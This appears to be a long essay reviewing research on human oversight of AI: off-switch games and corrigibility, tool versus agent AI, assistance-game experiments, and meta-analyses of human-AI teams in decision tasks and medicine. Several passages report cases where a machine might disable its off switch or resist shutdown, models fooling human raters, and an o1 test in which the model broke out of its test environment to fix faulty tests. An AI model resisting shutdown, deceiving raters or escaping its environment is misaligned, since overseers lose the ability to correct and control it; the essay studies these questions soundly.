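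Suppose the robot's plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The human can tell which it is, but she makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, whether the plan is good or bad.

| Robot's choice | Contribution if the plan is good | Contribution if the plan is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.2 × −20 = −4 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
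| Wait for a perfect judge | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait for a judge who errs at rate *e* | 8(1 − *e*) | −4*e* | 8 − 12*e* |

Waiting for a perfect judge doubles the value of the plan from 4 to 8, because she stops it only when it would do harm. If the judge errs with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, so it beats acting only if she errs less than a third of the time.

If the robot is instead 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so waiting is better only if the judge errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. As in the disagreement calculation, a person has to be far more accurate to improve the results of a machine that is nearly always right.

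The size of the possible harm matters just as much. If the bad outcome were −500 instead of −20, the robot that is 99 per cent sure would gain by waiting for a judge even if the judge erred up to about a third of the time. This is a good reason to keep a person in the loop for irreversible decisions, even when the machine is usually right and the person is fairly unreliable. But the argument holds only if the machine estimates the possible harm realistically.

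Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result for a human who always judges correctly. Waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than its other choices, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. The result depends on a link between the human's decision and the value of the plan. If the robot could instead be shut down by lightning that was equally likely to strike whether the plan was good or bad, it would gain nothing by allowing that risk.

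They also modelled a human who errs more often when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × (responsiveness of the human) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot's best guess).

Responsiveness means how much more likely the human is to allow a plan as its value rises. The first term is the benefit of a judge who reacts to the facts, and the second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the assumptions of a bell curve and a particular pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics.

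Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, because a robot with no idea what the human wants can't pick a plan worth proposing. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from, so the idea may be harder to apply to complicated work.

### Where the argument can fail

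As a machine learns what someone wants, its uncertainty shrinks and so does its incentive to wait. This is harmless if the machine's confidence is justified, but the theory does not guarantee that it will be. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, used real machine-learning models and a human of limited rationality, and again found that a machine will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whose game makes the human the only source of information about the goal, acknowledge that a machine with other sources might do better by disabling the switch, learning what it needs to know, and only then deciding whether to act.

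Some researchers have therefore looked for designs that rely less on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a proof that a small set of separate goals is enough to make a machine accept correction in a one-round off-switch game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the approach as lexicographic, meaning a lower goal counts only when the options tie on every higher one. If accepting correction ranks above finishing the task, the machine accepts correction no matter how confident it is about the task.

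The machine may also have the wrong model of the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a machine that wrongly judged a surgeon to be as unreliable as a toddler would ignore her for the same reason. Even when the machine's model is right, obedience isn't always best. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and colleagues that a machine acting on an imperfect person's underlying preferences can serve that person better than one following literal instructions. According to *The Oversight Game*, Garber and colleagues (2025) showed that private information can lead even a machine with the right goal to resist shutdown.

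The obvious response is to build better models of people. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve assistance games that also doesn't require the human to be rational. In the original simulations, the robot learned best when it modeled the human as good at the task but not perfect. These results help, but a designer still has to get the model roughly right for the people who will use the machine.

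The original game also fixes the person's wishes at the start, whereas real wishes change. A patient who wanted every possible treatment in January may want to go home in March, and a machine that has become sure of the January wishes could treat the new request as an error. Machines can also influence what people want. In the game, talking someone into a new preference earns nothing, because the reward depends on the original wishes and not on the person's approval. This is an advantage over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to earn high ratings. A model trained that way can earn high ratings by fooling the raters. But if wishes can change, somebody has to decide, outside the game, whether the machine should serve the old ones or the new ones.

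The off-switch game also can't settle whose wishes count. A patient may want another scan that her doctor thinks is unnecessary, while a second patient is waiting for the scanner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of several people with competing aims to future work. Even one person may be unable to rank two options, such as a longer life and a less painful one. Benavoli and colleagues extended the game to such choices, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues, partly from these choices, that a single numerical scale of value isn't enough.

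The off-switch theorem describes the incentives of a machine whose goal is to serve someone, but nobody yet knows how to build such a machine reliably. The theorem is therefore not evidence that today's AI systems will defer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building one "a difficult open problem" and proposes a method that would make a machine with any goal accept changes to that goal. Training is another possible answer. *The Veto Variable* attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano the idea that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make accepting correction a stable habit.

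### Tools and agents

A simpler way to keep people in control is to build machines that only give advice. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He criticised the institute, which hoped to design a superintelligent agent with safe goals. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if such a group switched on an agent it believed to be safe, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety.

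Karnofsky proposed "tool AI" instead, using Google Maps as his example. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would score best on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user its calculation in a readable form. Google Maps suggests a route, and the driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to trick its user, because it isn't trying to achieve anything. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, a tool stays at levels 2 to 4, where the computer offers options and the person acts.

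He did not think tools had to stay that way forever. If people reviewed a tool's proposals for collecting data and found that certain steps always worked, they could let it take those steps without review. Autonomy would then grow one task at a time, based on experience.

The essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. The first is economic. Suppose an AI works on a job for ten minutes and then waits ten minutes for a person's approval. Removing the person cuts the total from 20 minutes to ten. If a new model does the same work in one minute, removing the person cuts the total from 11 minutes to one. The faster model therefore raises the share of time spent waiting for the person from half to almost all of it. Gwern points to high-frequency trading, where a firm that put many people in the loop could not make a profit.

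Second, acting makes a system more intelligent, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, run an experiment, and stop when it has learned enough. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent is never worse than a tool. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so it does at least as well as the tool, and better when action helps.

The proof is of limited use for high-stakes work because it shows only that extra options can't hurt a machine that has the right goal and enough data to learn when to hold back. The dispute is about machines with the wrong goal, whose extra options include ways of doing harm. The economic argument is stronger, though it depends on buyers caring about speed. A hospital gains little from getting a diagnosis ten minutes earlier if the patient will wait a week for surgery. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the move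 to agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

Karnofsky had anticipated the objection that people would build agents in a race for power. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do so would probably also ignore theories of safe goals. He thought the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair point against the organisation he was criticising, but in making it he conceded that the existence of safe tools wouldn't prevent the race.

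As Gwern predicted, many developers now sell AI agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to user demand and business sense. It also cites a test in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix faulty tests, as a sign that systems sold as tools already take initiative. Yudkowsky and Soares are committed to the view that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, so their account of the companies' motives isn't neutral.

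The evidence for the argument about intelligence is more mixed. Language models get a great deal of their ability from the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict existing text without acting in the world. But Gwern observes that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could already imitate agents quite well. Karnofsky argued that designers could easily separate calculating an action from carrying it out. That separation turned out to make tools easy to convert into agents, since a program that writes out a plan becomes an agent once somebody connects it to a terminal. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the program might recommend this itself. If someone asks it for the most effective plan, and the AI is the most capable resource available, the best plan may be to put the AI in charge.

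An agent can stop and ask before an important step, so the spread of agents doesn't show that people no longer take part in decisions. Usage records are better evidence than sales figures for how much freedom users give their agents. But if tools keep turning into agents, safety will depend more on whether the agent has a reason to stop and ask, and assistance games are meant to provide that reason.

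### Testing assistance games at larger scale

For years researchers could solve only toy versions of these games, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried one with more than 10^400 possible goals. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person and an AI assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person can see the blueprint. Both gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake.

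An assistant trained with PPO, a standard learning method, did poorly. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build little or nothing. After much tuning, the best version still built only about 7 per cent of the house. The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but warned that this could be dangerous because an assistant might then stop the person from building to earn the points itself.

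AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and separates predicting the person's goal from choosing an action. One neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, what the person will do next, and how well the game is likely to go. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible moves and picks one that does well across the houses the person might have in mind.

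Training the assistants required a simulated person, so the researchers compared eight simulated players with real ones. Real players completed 42 per cent of a house in five minutes on average. A simulated player trained by PPO to maximise reward completed 96 per cent, the best pure imitation of human moves completed 17 per cent, and a mixture of imitation and planning completed 44 per cent. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models performed worst when paired with other simulated players, which supports the worry about wrong models of the person.

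They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants built more like today's commercial products. One predicted what the person would do next, like autocomplete for code. The other started from the same model and learned to imitate an expert human assistant. The table gives the results with the best simulated person, along with ratings from 16 real participants.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by simulated person | Share built by assistant | Helpfulness to real people (1 to 5) |
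|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | – | 4.0 |

Each participant built the same house five times, once for practice, then once alone and once with each of three assistants, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. When AssistanceZero had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

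The study is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful partner in a fairly complicated setting. The evidence that the method works better than the way companies train chatbots is weaker, because the imitation assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions with an expert, and the researchers did not test full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to the game. They also did not test the AI alone, which would have made little sense because an assistant that never sees the person act has no information about which house to build. The person contributes knowledge of the goal, so the team keeps its advantage however fast the assistant gets at placing blocks. But mistakes had low stakes, since a misplaced block is easy to remove, and nobody tested whether the assistant would let a player switch it off.

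*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for a human and an assistant who play repeatedly, where the assistant sees only the human's actions. Over time, the pair's average score approaches at least 63 per cent of what the best joint plan would have scored, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a higher percentage is computationally intractable. Learning can also be slow. The guaranteed limit on the average shortfall from that 63 per cent level shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds, which is a problem for a team that faces an emergency only once in ten years.

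Other researchers study how people and machines communicate. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies a block-building task in which the meaning of a person's move depends on what she would have done if she had wanted something else. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the assistance game to conversation, where the assistant must decide whether to ask a clarifying question or proceed with the task. Its experiments use a language model to play the user. The Minecraft results are an obvious reason to check how closely that simulated user resembles a real one.

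## What controlled experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

Their search of three research databases found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. A paper had to report an original experiment, give a numerical measure of performance for all three arms, and include enough detail to calculate how much the scores varied. The 74 papers described 106 experiments. Many of these tested several kinds of AI help or measured performance in several ways, so the researchers had 370 comparisons, or effect sizes.

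Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so the researchers converted all the results to one scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around the average), with a small correction for experiments with few participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If a test's standard deviation is ten percentage points, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

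The main result was that human-AI teams did worse than the better of the two partners working alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent interval −0.39 to −0.07). Teams did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74), which the researchers call augmentation rather than synergy. They had originally called it "weak synergy", but changed the name after a referee objected, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that Google, Word and "nearly any other computational tool" would pass the same test.

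When Vaccaro and colleagues compared teams with the AI alone, the teams did better by 0.30, though the interval, from −0.03 to 0.62, just includes zero. The main result of −0.23 comes from a harder comparison, with whichever partner was better in each experiment, and in about a third of the comparisons that was the person. An organisation that gave all these tasks to the AI would probably have done no better than the teams did. To beat the teams, it would have needed to know in advance which partner was better at which task. The main result is easy to misread as showing that the AI should have worked alone, and the university's press release, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), comes close to this when it reports that teams didn't surpass AI systems operating on their own.

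The comparison is also slightly biased against teams. If two partners are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and the analysis then compares the team with that higher score.

### When teams gained and when they lost

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features of the experiments that were associated with better or worse results. The table shows the average g for some of the groups they compared.

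| Group | Comparisons | Team against the better partner | Team against people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| AI explained its answer | 142 | −0.25 | 0.62 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | 0.65 |
| AI's confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 | 0.59 |
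| Confidence not shown | 269 | −0.29 | 0.66 |

Results depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Teams did better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the person, and worse when it was the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. When it was to classify images of birds, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people with the AI 90 per cent.

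We can roughly estimate how well the teams chose between partners who disagreed, assuming that the partners' errors were independent and that the teams were right whenever both partners were right and wrong whenever both were wrong. When only one partner was right, the hotel teams had to choose that partner's answer about 69 per cent of the time to match the AI alone, and they did so about 60 per cent of the time. The bird teams needed about 61 per cent to match the people working alone and reached about 86 per cent. Their target was a little lower, but they did better mainly because they were much better at choosing which partner to believe.

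Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, because someone who answers 55 per cent of two-choice questions correctly is barely doing better than guessing, and has little basis for deciding whether the AI has made a mistake. The pattern is also consistent with Amin and colleagues' model, in which an improving AI eventually does better alone than the team.

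The type of task mattered too. Teams lost on decision tasks, in which the participant chooses from a set of options or gives a number, as when diagnosing a patient or forecasting demand. They gained on creation tasks, in which the participant produces something open-ended, such as a summary or an image. The difference between the two was statistically significant, although the gain on creation (−0.09 to 0.48) could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation suits teams because it mixes work that needs a person's insight with routine work that an AI can do, such as filling in the standard parts of a document.

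A simpler possible explanation is that teams did better on creation tasks largely because people were still better than the AI at them. On these tasks, teams beat the AI alone by 1.07 but people alone by only 0.52, which suggests that people were usually the stronger partner. The researchers analysed each feature separately, so their results can't distinguish this explanation from the other one. Either way, most of the high-stakes work that hospitals, courts and armies want help with consists of decisions, where the average result was a loss.

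### How far to trust the average

The average of −0.23 stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when the researchers left out any single result, experiment or paper. But it poorly predicts how any particular team will perform, because the results varied widely, and the researchers estimate that about 98 per cent of this variation reflects something other than sampling error. In 140 (44 per cent) of the 315 decision results that measured accuracy, the team was more accurate than its better partner alone.

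Journals may prefer to publish successes, which would distort the average. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of this bias when they compared teams with the better partner, and they note that it would most likely have made teams look better than they are. They did find signs of it when they compared teams with people alone, so the figure of 0.64 is probably too high. They did not correct it because correction methods can introduce their own distortions.

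Many of the participants were crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. Experts and non-experts had the same average loss (−0.23), though the experts' interval (−0.51 to 0.04) allows for a small gain. Professionals in an experiment may also lack what makes them useful at work. A doctor who judges a photograph on a screen can't examine the patient or call the family, and so lacks the separate evidence that, in theory, gives a team its best chance of a gain.

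The meta-analysis also left out tasks that the person or the AI couldn't do alone, because one arm would have no score. The claim in *Atlas* is partly about such tasks, and the −0.23 isn't a test of it.

The AI systems were old by today's standards, and 65 of the 370 comparisons came from "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which researchers simulate an AI. Results improved over time, from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023. In response to a referee, the researchers described "potential signs of progress", perhaps because later experimenters tried harder to design for synergy. Another possible reason is that later experiments used AIs that were weaker relative to the people, which is where teams do well anyway. In the supplementary figures, teams' advantage over people alone changed little from 2020 to 2022, while their result against the AI alone went from −0.21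 to 0.82.

Another Nature Human Behaviour referee, commenting on an early version that covered 25 studies, objected that hospitals and courts keep people involved to guard against rare, very harmful errors rather than to raise average accuracy. The referee also argued that even an error rate of 0.1 per cent can cripple a software system. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and added that including people may be worthwhile even if this makes decisions slightly worse on average, provided it reduces the number of rare disasters.

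These experiments could hardly have detected a benefit from people catching rare errors. Some measured accuracy on as few as 15 images, others on as many as 500. If an AI makes a terrible mistake once in 1,000 cases, a test with 500 cases will contain no such mistake about 60 per cent of the time. The referee's argument is a good reason not to treat −0.23 as conclusive for high-stakes work. But it isn't evidence that people catch the rare errors, and they may check less carefully after seeing 999 good answers in a row.

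### Explanations, confidence scores and feedback

In the meta-analysis, neither explanations of the AI's answer nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average, though designers often hope they will help people choose better. The average loss was 0.25 for teams that got explanations and 0.21 for teams that did not. Confidence scores look more promising, with a loss of 0.12 for teams that got them and 0.29 for teams that did not, but that difference could be due to chance.

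The best-known experiments on explanations of AI answers appear in Bansal and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), which paired people with an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

An explanation describes how the AI reached its answer, and a wrong answer can come with a reasonable description. To spot the flaw, the person needs to know something about the task or the AI's usual mistakes. Confidence scores don't show how often the AI is right when the person disagrees with it, which is the problem behind the no-free-lunch theorem.

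People might learn it from experience, but most experiments gave them little chance to. For *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) went back to the same 74 papers and recorded whether participants found out the correct answer after each case. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no such feedback. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback.

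Teams with feedback gained 0.12 over the better partner, while teams without it lost 0.17, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also gave explanations. Those teams had a gain of 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) with feedback and a loss of 0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) without it. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against what happened and learn when the AI is reliable.

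The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Only 24 comparisons had both explanations and feedback, and no study randomized which participants got feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The two papers also report different numbers of comparisons with explanations, 172 in one and 142 in the other. Berger and colleagues themselves call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

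Berger and colleagues also cite an argument by Hullman and colleagues (2025) that some experiments in this field give participants so little information that even a perfectly rational person couldn't work out the right answer. If so, the experiments don't show that people are bad at using AI advice. Hospitals can't easily provide the feedback these experiments leave out, however. A radiologist may find out years later, or never, whether a scan she cleared contained a tumour. Berger and colleagues accept that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning.

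### Dividing the work

In more than 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer. Only three of the 106 experiments instead divided the job beforehand, giving each the part it does better.

In one study, by Lee and colleagues (2021), physical therapists reviewed an AI's analysis of each patient and gave feedback on particular features of it. The AI then used that feedback to make the assessment. It was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the AI without the feedback and 75 per cent for the therapists alone. This reverses the usual order, in which the AI supplies information and a person decides.

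Hemmer and colleagues (2023) used deferral, in which an AI passes some cases to a person. Their AI estimated how well a person would classify each image, kept the images where its confidence in its own answer was higher, and passed on the rest. The combination reached 84 per cent accuracy, against 75 per cent for the AI alone and 67 per cent for people alone. The team improved on the AI even though the AI was the stronger partner, a situation in which teams usually do worse than the AI alone.

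The third division of labor did worse than people working alone. Lai and colleagues (2022) had an AI draft summaries of online posts for people to edit. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI's own summaries and 5.8 for those people wrote themselves. People very commonly use language models this way, but editing a poor draft can produce worse writing than starting from scratch.

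The average gain across the three experiments was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The experiments show that dividing the work can succeed, but three are far too few to estimate how often it will.

### Generative AI and longer tasks

The 2024 meta-analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated it for generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, and the system will keep adding new studies as they appear. The October 2026 release covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

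Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The interval for the loss overlaps with the earlier one, so this doesn't show that teams have got worse, but better AI has not removed the problem. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons tested the AI alone, so more than nine in ten can't show whether the team beat the better partner.

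Dividing the work was again associated with better results, this time on both measures. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, which they hadn't been in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these patterns are exploratory, since studies that divide the work may differ in other ways. The automated method adds uncertainty because the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves and used a second AI model for a larger check, and two models can make the same mistakes. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the systems are probably older than those now in use.

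Most of these averages come from tasks with one answer or one product, whereas an AI agent may take dozens of steps. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built a shared workspace where a person and an agent can both edit a document, run searches and send messages without taking turns. When real users judged the results, the best collaborative agents beat fully autonomous ones 86 per cent of the time on planning a trip, 74 per cent on analysing a table of data and 66 per cent on writing a research paper's literature review.

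These wins are over the AI alone, so they don't establish synergy. They are also unsurprising for a task like travel planning, because only the traveller knows what kind of trip she wants. The person contributes knowledge of the goal, as in the Minecraft study of assistance games.

Collaboration also had drawbacks. In tests where a language model played the user, teams sometimes ran out of steps before finishing. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the autonomous agent delivered 87 per cent of its travel plans, with an average quality of 0.59 out of 1. The basic collaborative agent delivered 75 per cent, with an average quality of 0.64. If undelivered plans count as zero, the autonomous agent scores slightly higher, at 0.52 against 0.48. With real users, Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65 per cent of cases, and in 40 per cent the agent lost track of the situation. The models dated from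 2024, and newer ones may do better.

### An experiment where the team won

The best evidence for synergy in multi-step work comes from an inventory game in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The player sells one product and decides in each period how many units to order, after seeing past demand, the date and a description of the product. Every sale earns a profit and every leftover unit costs money to store. Orders may arrive late, and in one version some never arrive. The score is the player's profit as a share of the profit from meeting all demand with nothing ever left over.

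The 69 participants in this classroom experiment could play with three products, each under a different arrangement. In one, they saw the recommendation of a standard ordering formula and made the ordering decision. In another, they also saw the recommendation and reasoning of a language model that had access to the same formula. In the third, the language model placed the orders, and participants could give it written advice every four periods. For comparison, the researchers ran the formula alone, and ran the language model with the formula 100 times per product without a person.

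| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person with formula | 0.466 |
| Language model with formula | 0.482 |
| Language model with formula, person gives occasional advice | 0.464 |
| Person with formula and language model | 0.534 |

The team in the last row scored 0.534. The better of the two alternatives, the person without the language model and the language model without the person, averaged 0.484 across the products. The gain of about 10 per cent is very unlikely to be due to chance. The "person alone" still had the formula, which Baek and colleagues justify on the grounds that many companies already work this way.

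An average gain like this doesn't prove that anyone working with the AI beat both their own solo result and the AI's. If weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it, the group's average would still beat both the average person and the AI. Nobody played the same product both with and without the AI, so the researchers couldn't check for individual gains directly. They compared the distributions of scores instead. Suppose 70 per cent of people would score at most 0.5 if they could take the better of their own result and the AI's, but only 40 per cent of people working with the AI score that low. At least 30 per cent must then have gained from the teamwork. By this method, Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 60 per cent of players gained on one product, 30 per cent on another and 36 per cent on the third.

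In the same data, the gain looks smaller when compared with the better of each player's solo score and the AI's. By that standard, the average gain was 0.048 on one product, −0.012 on another and 0.022 on the third, and only the first was clearly different from zero. Some players gained from the partnership, but on one product they were roughly balanced by players who lost.

When people improved on the language model, they did so by noticing things it had missed. The formula counted lost orders as still on their way, and the language model sometimes followed it and ordered too little. The players realised that the goods weren't coming and ordered more. They also reacted to sudden changes in demand, and ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached. The language model could reason in these ways too, but not always at the same moments as the players. Baek and colleagues describe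 the two as imperfectly correlated reasoners, which is the condition the theory of synergy requires.

Unlike most of the earlier experiments, the game also gave players feedback. They saw the actual demand after every order, so they could learn how far to trust the advice. This fits Berger and colleagues' account, although the inventory study didn't test it by removing the feedback. Other features limit how far the result applies to high-stakes work. The game was voluntary and did not affect grades, there were only three products, and the AI on its own earned less than half of the theoretical maximum, which left plenty of room for a person to help.

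The benefit of human involvement depended on how the person took part. Players who approved or changed each order raised the score well above the language model's own. Players who could only give advice every four periods scored 0.464, no better than the language model alone. Baek and colleagues caution that stronger models, or better ways of turning a person's advice into action, could narrow or reverse that gap.

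## Experiments with doctors and language models

The debate about doctors and language models grew out of a small trial in late 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Both groups could also use their usual references, such as Google and the medical site UpToDate. About half the doctors were still in specialist training, and all had an hour to complete up to six cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been made public, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

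For each case, the doctor listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group had written them. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a moderate one.

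The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, three times each, and its median score was 92 per cent. If the doctors had used the researchers' prompt and copied its answers, they would have scored about 16 points higher.

GPT-4's score of 92 per cent is the share of points it earned, not the share of diagnoses it got right. Findings for and against the three candidate diagnoses earn 12 of the 19 points available for each case, and the final diagnosis earns only two. Part of GPT-4's lead may therefore come from filling in the form more thoroughly. The doctors' final diagnoses were somewhat better with GPT-4 than without it, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

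### Why GPT-4 helped so little

Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors didn't know how to get good answers out of GPT-4. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, whereas the doctors had no training in prompting, and a fifth of those in the GPT-4 group had never used it before. The researchers also suggested that a chatbot might help more if it pointed out findings that don't fit the doctor's diagnosis. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) adds that doctors may have stuck to their first impressions, or may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted those impressions. Sánchez also notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

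*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later analysis of doctors' chat logs. Some doctors pasted in the whole case, while others copied parts of it, wrote their own summaries or typed short searches. None of these approaches was associated with higher scores. But the doctors chose their own approach, so good and bad diagnosticians may have chosen differently.

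*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, tested doctors' decisions about what to do for a patient. According to Barone and colleagues, 92 doctors worked through five cases, and GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). Doctors using GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case, which might mean that they thought harder or had to check what GPT-4 told them.

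The two intervals overlap a great deal, so a true benefit of about 5 points in both trials would fit the results. The trials also used different cases and scoring. For both reasons, the results do not establish that language models help with treatment but not with diagnosis.

### Two opinions and a synthesis

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to fix the problem by changing how the doctor and the AI worked together. They used the same six cases and scoring as the first trial, and instructed GPT-4 to act as a diagnostic partner. They randomly assigned 70 doctors to one of two procedures.

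In the AI-second procedure, the doctor first answered the case using ordinary references, then pasted the case and the answer into the chat. GPT-4, instructed to analyse the case independently, listed five diagnoses and seven next steps. It then produced a synthesis in the form of a table showing whether each diagnosis came from the doctor, the AI or both, with a short critique of each. The doctor could discuss the case further before keeping or revising the original answer. In the AI-first procedure, the doctor pasted in the case at the start and saw GPT-4's analysis before answering, and the synthesis was optional.

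Doctors scored 85 per cent on average when the AI went first and 82 per cent when it went second, compared with 75 per cent using ordinary references. The 75 per cent comes from the AI-second group's first answers, not from a separate randomised group. People might put less effort into an answer they know they can revise, but the score is very close to the 74 per cent that unaided doctors achieved in the earlier trial.

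GPT-4 working alone scored 90 per cent according to the abstract, but 87 according to the results section. The journal version, Everett and colleagues' *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), kept both figures. It also reports a median of 89.5, so the abstract probably rounds the median while the results section gives the average. The doctors' scores are averages too, so 87 is the fairer comparison. The doctors scored slightly below that. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers graded only 30 of the AI's answers, too few to show that the two were equally good.

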